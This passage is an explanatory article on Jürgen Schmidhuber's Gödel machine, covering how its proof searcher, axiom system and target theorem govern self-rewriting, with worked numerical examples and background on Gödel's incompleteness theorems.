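# The Gödel machine and proof-based self-rewriting

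## What a Gödel machine is and the logic it rests on

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published the design in 2003. In his Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with suitable self-modifying software, and that it still cannot compute anything that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot.

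Bas Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, described the design in simple terms to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The machine runs two routines, a solver and a proof searcher, and a scheduler divides the computer's time between them. The solver does the machine's useful work, such as completing a series of tasks in some environment. The proof searcher looks for changes to the software that would be beneficial in the long run, as measured by a utility function that the programmer supplied at the start. It can read and overwrite all of the software, including itself and the scheduler, but the initial code allows a change only if there is a proof of its long-run benefit.

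In Schmidhuber's papers, the initial code includes an axiom system, A, that describes the hardware, the initial code itself, whatever the programmer knows about the environment, and the goal. The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are short programs that use six special instructions to build and output a proof. Each proof comes with a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when a proof reaches the *target theorem*, which states that running switchprog at a stated time yields more utility than continuing unchanged. The machine then runs switchprog, which can rewrite any of the machine's software. In a survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber explicitly allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. The requirement for a proof is also part of the code, so a rewrite can remove it too.

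### The part that earlier programs could not improve

A learning program changes part of itself with experience, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, but the rule that makes those changes usually stays as the programmer wrote it. A second rule can tune the first, say by adjusting the size of its steps, but then the second rule is fixed, and adding a third to tune it leaves the third fixed. In *Gödel Machines* (2005), Schmidhuber described all traditional problem-solving algorithms as hardwired in this sense, because people had to invent the better algorithm and prove that it was better. He proposed putting every rule, including the one that judges changes, into the same rewritable code.

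He had come close to this in the 1990s, when he and his colleagues built learners that could modify the way they modified themselves. A procedure called the success-story algorithm periodically reviewed the learner's history and undid changes that had not led to faster reward. By his account, these learners solved a hard task in an environment they could only partly observe. But the procedure judged each change by the reward measured afterward, so a change could survive just because it coincided with a lucky run.

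Measurement also has a more basic problem, which Schmidhuber (2009) explains in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*. If an agent has one life and its total reward over that life is what counts, the straightforward way to test a program is to run it until the end, which leaves time for only one test. A proof can establish the result of a test without the test being run, and this is the main reason for putting something as cumbersome as formal proof at the centre of a learning machine.

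General problem solvers with built-in proof searchers already existed by then. Marcus Hutter, in the same laboratory, had designed solvers that search for programs with provable guarantees, but these solvers could not alter their own proof searcher. They are *asymptotically optimal*, which can be a weak guarantee.

Computer scientists describe the speed of a method by how its number of steps grows with the size $k$ of the problem, and they usually ignore constant factors. If the best method needs $f(k)$ steps, another method is asymptotically optimal when it needs at most $c \cdot f(k)$, for some number $c$ that does not depend on $k$. The usual notation, $O(f(k))$, omits $c$. Suppose the best method takes $k^2$ steps, an asymptotically optimal one takes $10^{1000} \cdot k^2$, and a third takes $2^k$. The third is asymptotically far worse than the second, because $2^k$ eventually exceeds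 any constant multiple of $k^2$. But the third method takes fewer steps until about $k = 3{,}345$, where both need about $10^{1007}$, so it is faster on every problem that could be solved within a human lifetime.

Schmidhuber says the constant slowdowns in Hutter's solvers are typically far larger than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine's utility function can count every step, so removing a huge constant counts as an improvement, provided the machine can prove it. However, in a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he granted that nobody can ignore the constant overhead of universal solvers, including the Gödel machine, for the small problems of everyday life. He gave this as the reason his group also worked on neural networks, which have no proof of optimality but are much more practical.

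The hope behind the Gödel machine appears earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a British statistician, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them, but declined to guess what principles they would use. In his lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber presents the Gödel machine as a formal version, "in a certain sense", of these remarks. The design specifies precisely when a machine should accept a change to itself, but it does not include Good's further claim that each improvement would lead to another. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof of a target theorem runs its first solver for life.

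The publications run from 2003 to 2009, and their technical core changes little. The first was a technical report, which Schmidhuber kept revising until 2006, when he also listed it as a chapter in a collection on artificial general intelligence. At a conference on neural networks, Schmidhuber (2005) contrasted the design with Hutter's fixed systems. In his other 2005 paper, he argued that the machine gives a "technical justification" of consciousness, in the limited sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour, and that this ability makes it an optimal problem solver. The 2009 article in the journal *Cognitive Computation* is the fullest late account. It also shows that he wanted a lasting result, since he writes that theorems last while heuristics tend to be replaced by better ones the next year.

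### Expected utility

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ the machine's last step. The symbol $E_\mu$ is the average under a probability distribution $\mu$ over the environment's possible responses. The design also allows other goals, such as the worst-case reward, as long as the programmer can write them down formally.

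Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its solver earns 1 unit of reward every 10 steps. If it continues unchanged, it will earn 100 units. Installing a rewrite would take 200 steps, during which the solver would earn nothing. With probability 0.8 the new solver earns 2 units every 10 steps, and with probability 0.2 it is no better than the old one. The expected reward from switching is then $0.8 \times 160 + 0.2 \times 80 = 144$ units, so the machine should switch. This is the right decision given the information available beforehand, even though the machine might end up with 80 units instead of 100.

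With 300 steps left, the same rewrite is worth 18, while doing nothing is worth 30. The two options are equal in value at 450 steps. The target theorem therefore has to name a time, because the truth of "this rewrite is useful" depends on when the rewrite would start. Proof search draws on the same supply of steps, so each step it uses is unavailable to the solver.

### Formal systems and proofs

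A formal system has a grammar that defines which strings of symbols count as statements. Its *axioms* are the statements it starts from, and its *inference rules* are mechanical procedures for deriving new statements from old ones. A *proof* is a list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A *theorem* is the last line of a proof.

A toy system for addition, which writes numbers as strokes, has one axiom, `| + | = ||`, and two rules. The left rule goes from `x + y = z` to `x| + y = z|`, and the right rule goes from `x + y = z` to `x + y| = z|`. The following is a proof that two plus three is five:

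```
1.   | + | = ||           axiom
2.   || + | = |||         from line 1, left rule
3.   || + || = ||||       from line 2, right rule
4.   || + ||| = |||||     from line 3, right rule
```

Nobody needs to know what the strokes mean in order to check this. One compares shapes, which a computer does well.

Proofs about machines work in the same way. Suppose one axiom is that a counter holds 7 at step 1, and another is that if the counter holds $n$ at any step, it holds $n+1$ at the next. The most common inference rule, *modus ponens*, derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Applying it to these axioms proves that the counter holds 8 at step 2, then 9 at step 3, and so on. A.I. textbooks contain many less trivial statements about what a program will do, and with enough axioms about the hardware, a program can derive these as strings too.

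Checking a proof takes one pass over its lines, but finding one can take far longer. Suppose a searcher can choose among ten moves at each line, and the shortest proof has twenty lines. There are $10^{20}$ sequences of that length, so a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to go through them all. Schmidhuber notes that, in general, a brute-force searcher, which goes through all proofs in order of size, needs time exponential in the size of the proof it finds.

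Searching for a proof is easier in the stroke system, because each rule makes the line longer, so a searcher can tell when a line is already too long to lead to the target. Modus ponens can produce a shorter line, since "Q" can be much shorter than "if P then Q". The proof of a short theorem may therefore need very long lines, and the theorem's length gives no clue to how long.

### How a program can contain its own description

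The axiom system A describes the initial program, and A is also a part of the initial program. This can look like a map that must include a picture of itself, with a smaller picture inside that one, without end. Two lines of the programming language Python show that there need be no regress:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap at `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template's own text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output is exactly these two lines. The program contains a single copy of the template and uses it twice, once as a pattern and once as the text to insert. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem generalizes the trick. For anything that a program might compute from its own text, one can write a program that obtains its full text and computes it.

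On a real computer, a program can also describe itself more directly, by looking up its code in memory. Schmidhuber's proof techniques may read any part of the machine's storage, including the initial code. A program's running state is harder to describe than its code because it changes while it is being read. Steunebrink pointed out to Muehlhauser that automated reasoning commonly assumes that the data stay fixed during the reasoning, an assumption that fails when the data include the reasoner's own state.

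In 1931 Kurt Gödel had found a way to do the same thing inside arithmetic, where there is no memory to read and the only objects are whole numbers. He gave each symbol a number, and each string of symbols a number that can be decoded to recover the string. If the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 3, the statement "0=0" gets the number $2^1 \times 3^3 \times 5^1 = 270$, where the successive primes mark the positions and the exponents give the symbols. Factorising 270 recovers the statement. The fact that the statement has three symbols becomes the fact that 270 has three different prime factors. A proof is a list of strings, so it gets a number too. "The number $n$ codes a proof of the statement with code $m$" is then a relation between two numbers that can be checked by calculation, and a formal system for arithmetic can prove things about its own proofs.

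### Gödel's two theorems, and why consistency is not truth

A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement. A system is *sound* if all its theorems are true. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. If the counter in the earlier example really held 9 at step 1, the axioms about it would still be consistent, but every value they yield for the counter would be wrong.

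Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, runs as follows. Let T be a consistent formal system whose axioms a computer program can list, and which proves the elementary facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Then there is a statement in the language of T that T neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel's original version assumed somewhat more than consistency.)

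Gödel's example was a statement G that is equivalent, through the number coding, to "T has no proof of G". Suppose T proved G. Some number would then code that proof, and T could confirm this by calculation. T would therefore also prove that it has a proof of G, which is equivalent to the negation of G. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

The second theorem concerns Con(T), the arithmetical statement that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and contains enough arithmetic to reason by induction about its own proofs, then T does not prove Con(T). Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, has more than enough. Other systems may still prove Con(T), and standard set theory does prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem, a related result, concerns soundness. As the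 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains it, a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that all its own theorems are true.

The second incompleteness theorem can be used to build a consistent system that proves a false statement about the natural numbers. Assume, as nearly all mathematicians do, that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, and add the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom. If the enlarged system were inconsistent, PA alone would prove Con(PA) by contradiction, which the second theorem rules out. So the enlarged system is consistent, yet it proves that PA is inconsistent, which is false.

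Checking cases inside the system would never expose the error. For each particular number, the system correctly proves that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, yet it also proves that some number does. Although the system is consistent, it even proves its own inconsistency, because a contradiction that follows from some of its axioms follows from all of them. Consistency is therefore a weak guarantee, and a user who wants to act on what a system proves needs its theorems to be true.

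In the 2009 article, Schmidhuber credits Gödel's "self-reference trick" and claims to use it "in a new way". Gödel constructed a formula about its own provability, while Schmidhuber describes a program that searches for proofs about its own future. The target theorem compares switching now with continuing to run the present code, which includes the search that is producing the proof. Schmidhuber did not mean the name "Gödel machine" to suggest that the machine illustrates or escapes the limits for which Gödel is best known, and he told his audience at Serious Science that Gödel machines cannot overcome them in any way. A footnote to the 2005 paper on consciousness distinguishes the Gödel machine from "Gödel's putative theorem-proving machine", a different idea that the physicist Roger Penrose had written about.

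## How the machine runs and when it rewrites itself

The six special instructions and the target theorem are part of a representative example that Schmidhuber worked out in the 2006 revision of his technical report. Another Gödel machine could have different hardware, a different solver or a different proof search, but this one is described in enough detail to follow from its first step to its first rewrite.

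### Storage, clock and software

The machine has a single life of $T$ steps, and the programmer may or may not know $T$ in advance. At each step $t$, the entire contents of the machine's storage form one string of bits, the state $s(t)$. The notation $s_{m:n}(t)$ picks out bits $m$ to $n$ of that string, so $s_{7:9}(1)$ means the seventh, eighth and ninth bits at the first step. The environment has a state of its own, $Env(t)$. In each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which a fixed transition function $F$ describes:

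$$s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$$

On an ordinary processor, $F$ amounts to executing the instruction at the current address and moving on to the next. The formula includes the environment because the machine's inputs come from it. $Env(t)$ may depend on the machine's earlier outputs, and that dependence may be partly random.

Four parts of $s$ are named *time*, *x*, *y* and *p*. The variable *time* holds the current step number in binary, and the hardware increases it by one at every step. The variable *x* holds the latest input. It changes only after a program executes an instruction requesting input, and Schmidhuber recommends leaving enough time between inputs for a program to copy each one into internal storage. The variable *y* holds the output, which starts as '0' and could be, for example, a control signal for a robot. The fourth part, *p*, is the software.

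At step 1 the software, $p(1)$, consists of the solver $e(1)$, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and the proof searcher with its axiom system A. Both routines use working memory. The proof searcher's memory holds the proof technique under test, a scratch area $s^p$ for that technique, and the string *proof*, in which the current proof grows line by line. It also holds the string *switchprog* and a bit, *switchbit*, which starts at 0.

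The utility function $u(s, Env)$ is the expected sum of rewards from now to step $T$, where "now" is the value of *time* in $s$. This means $u$ can be applied to states the machine has not reached yet or never will, as the target theorem requires. $T$ can also depend on what the machine does. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot dies when its fuel tank is empty, so finding a fuel depot adds steps to the sum.

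### How a proof grows

A proof technique is a program written in a general-purpose language. Schmidhuber suggests a variant of Prolog or something like Forth. A technique can do arithmetic, define functions and read any part of $s$, and it can write a very long proof with a loop of a few instructions. The searcher empties *proof* and $s^p$ before it tests each new technique, and the technique can change *proof* only through special instructions.

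The axioms are numbered, and `get-axiom(n)` appends the $n$-th one to the proof. They cover the hardware, the rewards, the environment, probability and arithmetic, the machine's initial state, and the utility function. The proof technique computes $n$, so it can append an axiom such as $s_{7:9}(1) = \text{'010'}$ without listing all the others.

`apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the $k$-th inference rule to lines $m$ and $n$ of the proof and appends the result. In the earlier example of the counter, if rule 1 is modus ponens and lines 4 and 5 are its two premises, `apply-rule(1, 4, 5)` appends "the counter holds 8 at step 2". If the rule does not apply to the two lines, the searcher interrupts the technique.

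`delete-theorem(m)` removes line $m$ to free storage, and later steps can no longer use that line. Schmidhuber's 2005 conference version, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, listed only the other five instructions, so an entire proof had to fit into storage.

`set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits $m$ to $n$ of the scratch area $s^p$ into *switchprog*, if those bits exist. A technique uses this instruction to propose a rewrite. It can write any program in its scratch area, and the program has no effect until the machine runs it.

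`state2theorem(m, n)` is the least conventional of the six instructions. It reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the machine's storage and appends them as a theorem with a time stamp. If a technique calls `state2theorem(6, 9)` at step 7,770,000, the theorem might be $s_{6:9}(7775555) = \text{'1001'}$. The stamp is 5,555 steps later than the call because the instruction takes that long to do its preliminary checks and read the clock. Lines from `state2theorem` are observations, unlike the other lines of a proof. Schmidhuber accepts them because the computation has already shown that they are true, and because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. They also bring inputs from the environment into the proof.

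Some parts of storage change while a program reads them, such as the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the current instruction. `state2theorem` therefore does nothing unless it finds that the requested bits would stay fixed during the reading. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that a program can inspect itself in two ways. It can read its live registers, which the reading will probably change, or it can request a snapshot, which does not change. Schmidhuber also suggests a kind of snapshot, in which the hardware copies its fast variables into a reserved area every $c$ steps. A proof technique can sometimes analyse the code to deduce a value that it cannot read, such as where the instruction pointer will be at a given step.

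Only three instructions add lines to a proof: `get-axiom` adds an axiom, `apply-rule` adds a consequence of existing lines, and `state2theorem` adds an observation. If all the lines so far are correct, the next one is correct too, so the finished proof doesn't need to be verified. Verifying it afterwards might not even be possible, because lines can be deleted and the remaining ones may no longer show why the last one follows.

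"Correct" here means correct relative to A, since `get-axiom` adds a false axiom about the hardware just as readily as a true one.

### The target theorem

A technique that believes it has finished would be a misleading way to describe the last of the six instructions, `check()`, because the test is purely a matter of form. The last line of the proof must be a string of this shape:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'}), Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'0'}), Env(t_1)]$$

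The symbol $\oplus$ denotes substitution, so $s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'})$ is the state at step $t_1$ with *switchbit* set to 1, whatever its real value. The left side is the expected reward from $t_1$ onward if the bit is 1 and *switchprog* takes over, and the right side is the expected reward if the bit is 0 and the present software continues, including its search for other rewrites. This reading requires the code that runs at $t_1$ to branch on the bit. The two states agree in every other bit and the environment is the same, so any difference in utility comes from the switch.

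The program *switchprog* appears in the formula only as part of $s(t_1)$, the state at $t_1$, which contains whatever program is in *switchprog* by then. If that program is harmful, the inequality is false, and a sound axiom system does not prove it. A technique therefore cannot prove that one program is useful and then get a harmful one accepted by substituting it before calling `check()`.

In his Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber paraphrases the target theorem as a guarantee of more reward per unit of time. The theorem's inequality is stricter, because it compares total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and installing a rewrite takes time.

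A proof only has to establish which total is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If installing the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating either total.

He also allows a relaxed version with $\geq$ in place of $>$. A machine with this version rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not lower expected reward, so it can also make changes that leave expected reward the same.

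### From the proof to the rewrite

The theorem is about a particular step, $t_1$, and the machine needs time to find the proof, recognise it and act on it. A technique therefore has to choose a $t_1$ that is still in the future when the proof is complete. Schmidhuber describes what happens when the technique then calls `check()`:

1. `check()` tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
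2. If it does, a short built-in routine works out whether there is enough time left to set *switchbit* before *time* reaches $t_1$. If there is not, `check()` exits and nothing changes.
3. If there is, `check()` sets *switchbit* to 1. No other instruction can do this.
4. It reads *time* again and again until the value is greater than $t_1$, which ensures that the bit really was 1 at $t_1$, as in the left side of the theorem.
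5. It transfers control to *switchprog*. There is no other way to start that program.

A proof completed after $t_1$ is useless, even if the rewrite would still be good. The proof technique would have to prove a new target theorem with a later $t_1$.

Schmidhuber specifies that once *switchprog* has control, it can overwrite all of $s$ except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and *x*. If software could write to *time*, the deadline would have no effect. In Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom, the machine earns 3 units whenever the input '11' appears in two particular bits of $s$. He assumes that only external inputs can change those bits, so a program cannot earn reward by writing '11' there itself.

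None of these five steps returns the machine to its previous activity. The search for further rewrites resumes only if *switchprog* resets *switchbit* to 0 and passes control back to *p*, or to a new version of it. The steps also don't include saving a copy of the old software. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that an agent that modifies its own software may not be able to undo the change, so it has to be very sure of what it is doing. In Schmidhuber's design, that certainty has to come from the proof. If *switchprog* would leave the machine idle, the left side of the target theorem already accounts for the lost reward.

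### A lever and a long set-up phase

Schmidhuber's own example starts with a very general solver, Hutter's AIXI(t,l). Before acting, AIXI(t,l) examines every proof of length up to $L$ and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each turn, it then follows whichever of these programs predicts the highest reward for itself. The set-up takes on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$ steps. Asymptotic analysis ignores this kind of constant overhead, but a utility function can include it.

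Schmidhuber puts this solver in an environment where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. He gives no numbers, so suppose that $L$ is 30 and the set-up takes exactly $30 \cdot 2^{30}$ steps, or about 32.2 billion. If the solver gets half of the machine's time, the set-up ends after about 64.4 billion steps. Also suppose that the machine runs for $T = 100$ billion steps, and that it earns 1 unit of reward for every step in which *y* is '1' (lever pressed) and nothing for any other step. Without a rewrite, the machine would earn at most about 35.6 billion units, and only if the solver pressed the lever from the moment its set-up ended.

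Just before step 1,000,000, the searcher is testing a technique that has put a two-part program into *switchprog*: set *y* to '1', then loop forever. The technique has chosen $t_1 = 1{,}000{,}001$. There are then $N = 99{,}999{,}000{,}000$ steps left, counting $t_1$ itself. Suppose it takes 20 steps to hand over control and press the lever. Suppose also that if the machine does not switch at $t_1$, it needs at least 100 steps to prove another target theorem, pass `check()` again and start some other *switchprog*. In outline, the proof looks like this:

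```
1.  a step earns 1 if y = '1', otherwise 0                get-axiom
2.  switchprog holds "set y to '1', then loop"            state2theorem
3.  if switchbit = 1 at t1, y = '1' from t1 + 20 to T     from 2, hardware axioms
4.  so switching earns N - 20                            from 1, 3
5.  the solver is at an early stage of its set-up         state2theorem
6.  if switchbit = 0 at t1, y = '0' until t1 + 100        from 5, hardware and code axioms
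7.  so not switching earns at most N - 100                from 1, 6
8.  switching at t1 earns more than not switching         from 4, 7
```

Each line stands for many lines of formal proof, but none requires a long calculation. Line 6 holds because the set-up code contains no instruction that writes to *y*, proof techniques cannot write to *y*, and no other *switchprog* can start before $t_1 + 100$.

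Line 7 keeps the proof short. After the 100 steps, the machine that did not switch might do almost anything, such as find a better *switchprog*, or complete the set-up and follow one of up to $2^l$ programs, where $l$ is the maximum program length that AIXI(t,l) allows. The proof does not depend on which of these happens, because the reward axiom limits reward to 1 unit per step, and pressing the lever already earns that. The machine therefore could not make up for the 80 steps it had lost.

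At step 999,500 the technique calls `check()`, which takes 200 steps to recognise line 8 as a target theorem. That leaves 301 steps until $t_1$, enough to set *switchbit*. `check()` sets the bit, waits for the clock to pass 1,000,001, and starts *switchprog*. The machine begins to earn twenty steps after $t_1$ and earns 99,998,999,980 units by the end of its life. The proof guarantees an advantage of only 80 units, but the machine gains more than 64 billion units compared with letting the set-up run to its end.

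If the technique had chosen $t_1 = 999{,}600$, `check()` would have exited without a rewrite. A technique can avoid this by leaving a generous margin before $t_1$, but the lever stays unpressed while the machine waits. The inequality does not count this loss because both sides start at $t_1$. A proof for a $t_1$ ten billion steps later could be just as valid, and a machine that waited for it would lose ten billion units. The target theorem establishes only that switching at $t_1$ is better than not switching then, without comparing $t_1$ to any earlier step.

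The proof also depends on the ceiling on reward. Suppose the axioms allowed for some other action that earns 5 units per step, and that the solver would discover it at the end of its set-up. Not switching would then yield about 178 billion units, nearly twice as much as the lever. The inequality would be false, and to prove anything the technique would have to account for what the solver is likely to find, which is much harder than comparing $N - 20$ with $N - 100$.

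### What a rewrite can change

The lever program never returns control, so the machine makes no rewrites after the first. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to be less drastic. One of the simplest only changes how time is divided between the solver and the proof searcher. If the solver gets more time, the proof must still show that the gain outweighs the loss from slowing the search for later rewrites.

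A rewrite can also change the solver alone. If the solver stores past events, the searcher may be able to prove that the solver should carry out experiments to learn more about the environment. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and a lever that gives 1 unit of reward per step. A second, untried lever has a 0.1 probability of giving 2 units on every step and otherwise always gives nothing, and 10 steps are enough to find out which. Trying it has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 2{,}000 + 0.9 \times 990 = 1{,}091$ units, compared with 1,000 for staying with the known lever, even though the machine will probably lose 10 units and return to the known lever. Schmidhuber presents this as a principled answer to the problem of exploration and exploitation, which is the question of how much reward a learner should give up to gather information.

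He does not expect many machines to abandon proof search altogether. More often, a rewrite would speed up some of the proof searcher's subroutines, as in the example where one subroutine's speed is doubled, or change the order in which the searcher produces proofs to suit the problem.

The machine might also prove that it should add theorems to its axioms, or replace some axioms with theorems that follow from them. In the 2009 article, Schmidhuber adds that the change must be provably useful according to the old axioms. Adding an already proved theorem makes later proofs shorter, because they can start from it, but it does not make any new statement provable. Replacing an axiom with a weaker theorem may make some statements unprovable.

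The same kind of condition applies to the utility function and the form of the target theorem, which the machine may replace only if the replacement is better by the old standard. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a machine might adopt a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards for no effort. In the lever environment, a rewrite could make the utility function count each press as a million units. That rewrite would produce no extra presses, so it would gain nothing by the old function, and any steps lost installing it would count against it.

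Small rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent at 8:00 p.m. with an empty fridge and a supermarket that closes at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, let alone a better policy for the rest of its life. But it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now, and the relaxed target theorem lets it make just that change and work out the route on the way.

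In what Schmidhuber calls "uninteresting environments", the machine does best by becoming dumb. If the task is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can instead leave the proof searcher in storage and never run it again, as the lever program does.

A rewrite can lead to new hardware. Suppose a machine has a hard problem to solve and its axioms imply that it will run for 100 years. It might prove that it should spend the first 10 years building a faster computer from materials in its environment. If reward is proportional to computing speed and the machine receives none while it builds, the new computer has to be only about 11 percent faster to make up for the lost time, because $90 \times 1.11$ is roughly 100. Proving that the new computer will work is difficult because the machine's hardware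 axioms describe its current computer. The proof must therefore start from its axioms about the physical environment.

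## What the machine must be told about its hardware, environment and goal

Every proof in a Gödel machine starts from the axiom system A, which a programmer writes before the machine runs. Schmidhuber divides its axioms into six groups, which `get-axiom` draws from.

The hardware axioms specify how each part of storage, apart from the input *x*, changes from one step to the next. His example is a processor that keeps its instruction pointer in the first 64 bits of storage:

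$$\forall t\, \forall n: [\,0 < n < 2^{64}-1 \,\wedge\, 1 < t < T \,\wedge\, string2num(s_{1:64}(t)) = n \,\wedge\, s_{65}(t) = \text{'0'}\,] \rightarrow string2num(s_{1:64}(t+1)) = n+1$$

Bit 65 signals a jump to another address. If it is 0 and the pointer holds a number $n$ above zero and below the largest 64-bit value, the pointer holds $n+1$ at the next step.

The reward axioms assign values to inputs, as in the earlier example where '11' earns 3 units. Formally, for any two steps $t_1 < t_2$ of the machine's life, if bits 17 and 18 hold '11' at $t_2$, the total reward from $t_1$ to $t_2$ is 3 more than the total from $t_1$ to the step before $t_2$. Other reward axioms set how much each hardware instruction and physical action counts against the machine, and the penalty for events such as a robot bumping into an obstacle. Further axioms define how these rewards and deductions combine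 into the value of the machine's whole life.

The environment axioms restrict which inputs can follow which outputs. Schmidhuber gives no formula for these axioms, but he gives a theorem that a machine might derive using them. Suppose five particular bits of storage hold '01011' at some step, and five particular bits of the input are all 0. Then in every environment that the axioms allow, there is a step within the next 15,597 at which six other input bits hold '011011' with a probability above 0.998. That step can differ between environments.

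The uncertainty axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and string manipulation. A proof needs them to derive bounds on expected reward from facts about hardware and inputs. The initial-state axioms give the contents of storage at step 1, including the code, and the utility axioms define $u$.

Axioms about hardware and environment can be false because they describe physical things. The utility function defines what counts as success, so it is neither true nor false, but a programmer can still define success badly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies a self-improving program with the same six groups, in which the program receives both A and the utility function from outside as read-only data. A Gödel machine can rewrite either of them, but a programmer still has to write the first version.

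### Describing an unknown environment

The programmer does not have to know $\mu$, the probability distribution that defines the expected value in the utility function. The axioms can instead specify a set $M$ of distributions that includes $\mu$, and Schmidhuber lists several choices of $M$, from very wide to very narrow.

At its broadest, $M$ contains every distribution that a program can compute from the history so far. It can also include limit-computable distributions, for which a program can only produce a series of guesses that eventually settle. A narrower assumption is that the environment is an unknown deterministic program drawn from Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. A still narrower assumption is a Markovian interface, where the current input always identifies the environment's state, so earlier inputs add no information.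 In the narrowest case, the axioms describe one completely predictable world.

Widening $M$ makes it more likely to include the real environment $\mu$, but makes proofs harder. Suppose $M$ contains two environments. Pressing a lever earns 1 unit per step in one and loses 1 unit per step in the other, while doing nothing earns 0 in both. If the axioms state only that $\mu$ is one of the two, the machine cannot prove that it should press the lever, because the proof would have to hold in both environments. If $M$ contains all computable distributions, it includes an environment that penalizes almost any given course of action.

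The axioms therefore usually need to give the environments probabilities as well as list them. If the first environment has probability 0.9, pressing the lever is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ units per step, and the proof is short. The Speed Prior supplies these probabilities for a very large class of environments, and Schmidhuber uses it for the robot that has to find fuel depots to stay alive. He points out that it permits near-optimal predictions by a computable method. But adopting it is a substantial assumption, since the robot's surroundings may not be easy to compute.

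If physics makes essential use of all the real numbers, there might be no program that can compute the environment. Schmidhuber argues that the machine may still find a strategy that provably maximizes utility, because a theorem about uncomputable objects is still a finite string of symbols, and physics textbooks are full of such theorems. If the machine cannot find such a strategy, he argues, humans have no fundamental advantage over it.

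### How evidence enters a proof

If the machine had only the weights, its expectations would stay as they were at step 1. The instruction `state2theorem` lets them change, because the observations it adds to a proof can include inputs. Since $u$ is an expected value *given* the state $s$, a stored input can change what the machine can prove about utility.

Suppose $M$ contains two equally probable environments. Each press of a lever yields 1 unit of reward with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other, independently of earlier presses. Without the lever, the solver already gets a guaranteed 0.85 units per step. A candidate rewrite would press the lever for all the machine's remaining steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that many steps remain and that the machine would find no other rewrite.

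Before any trial, the expected reward from pressing the lever is 0.5 units. If the solver's first press yields a reward, the generous environment becomes nine times as probable as the mean one, and the expected reward rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is still less than 0.85. A second reward makes the ratio 81 to 1 and raises the expected reward to about 0.89. The target theorem is now true, and a proof technique can derive it by reading both rewards from storage with `state2theorem` and applying the axioms of probability.

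However, `state2theorem` establishes only what the machine's storage contained. It can show that bits 17 and 18 held '11' at step 5,000, but concluding from this that the lever gave a reward requires an axiom about how those bits are set. If a sensor is stuck at '11', that conclusion can be false even though the bits were read correctly.

### The objection that nobody can axiomatize the real world

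The most common doubt about the design is whether formal proof makes sense outside a computer. The objection has three premises:

1. The machine rewrites itself only after a proof, and a proof contains nothing that was not already implicit in its axioms and observations.
2. The benefit of a rewrite usually depends on how the environment will respond, so the proof needs axioms about the environment.
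3. Nobody has exact and certain knowledge of a real environment.

A programmer would then have to either include the doubtful axioms, some of which are probably false, or leave them out and have a machine that proves little of interest.

Schmidhuber accepts the first premise and writes that A must be strong enough to permit proofs of target theorems. He could point to exceptions to the second. For example, when a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, most of the proof concerns hardware and code, and with the relaxed target theorem it only has to show that the faster subroutine does no harm.

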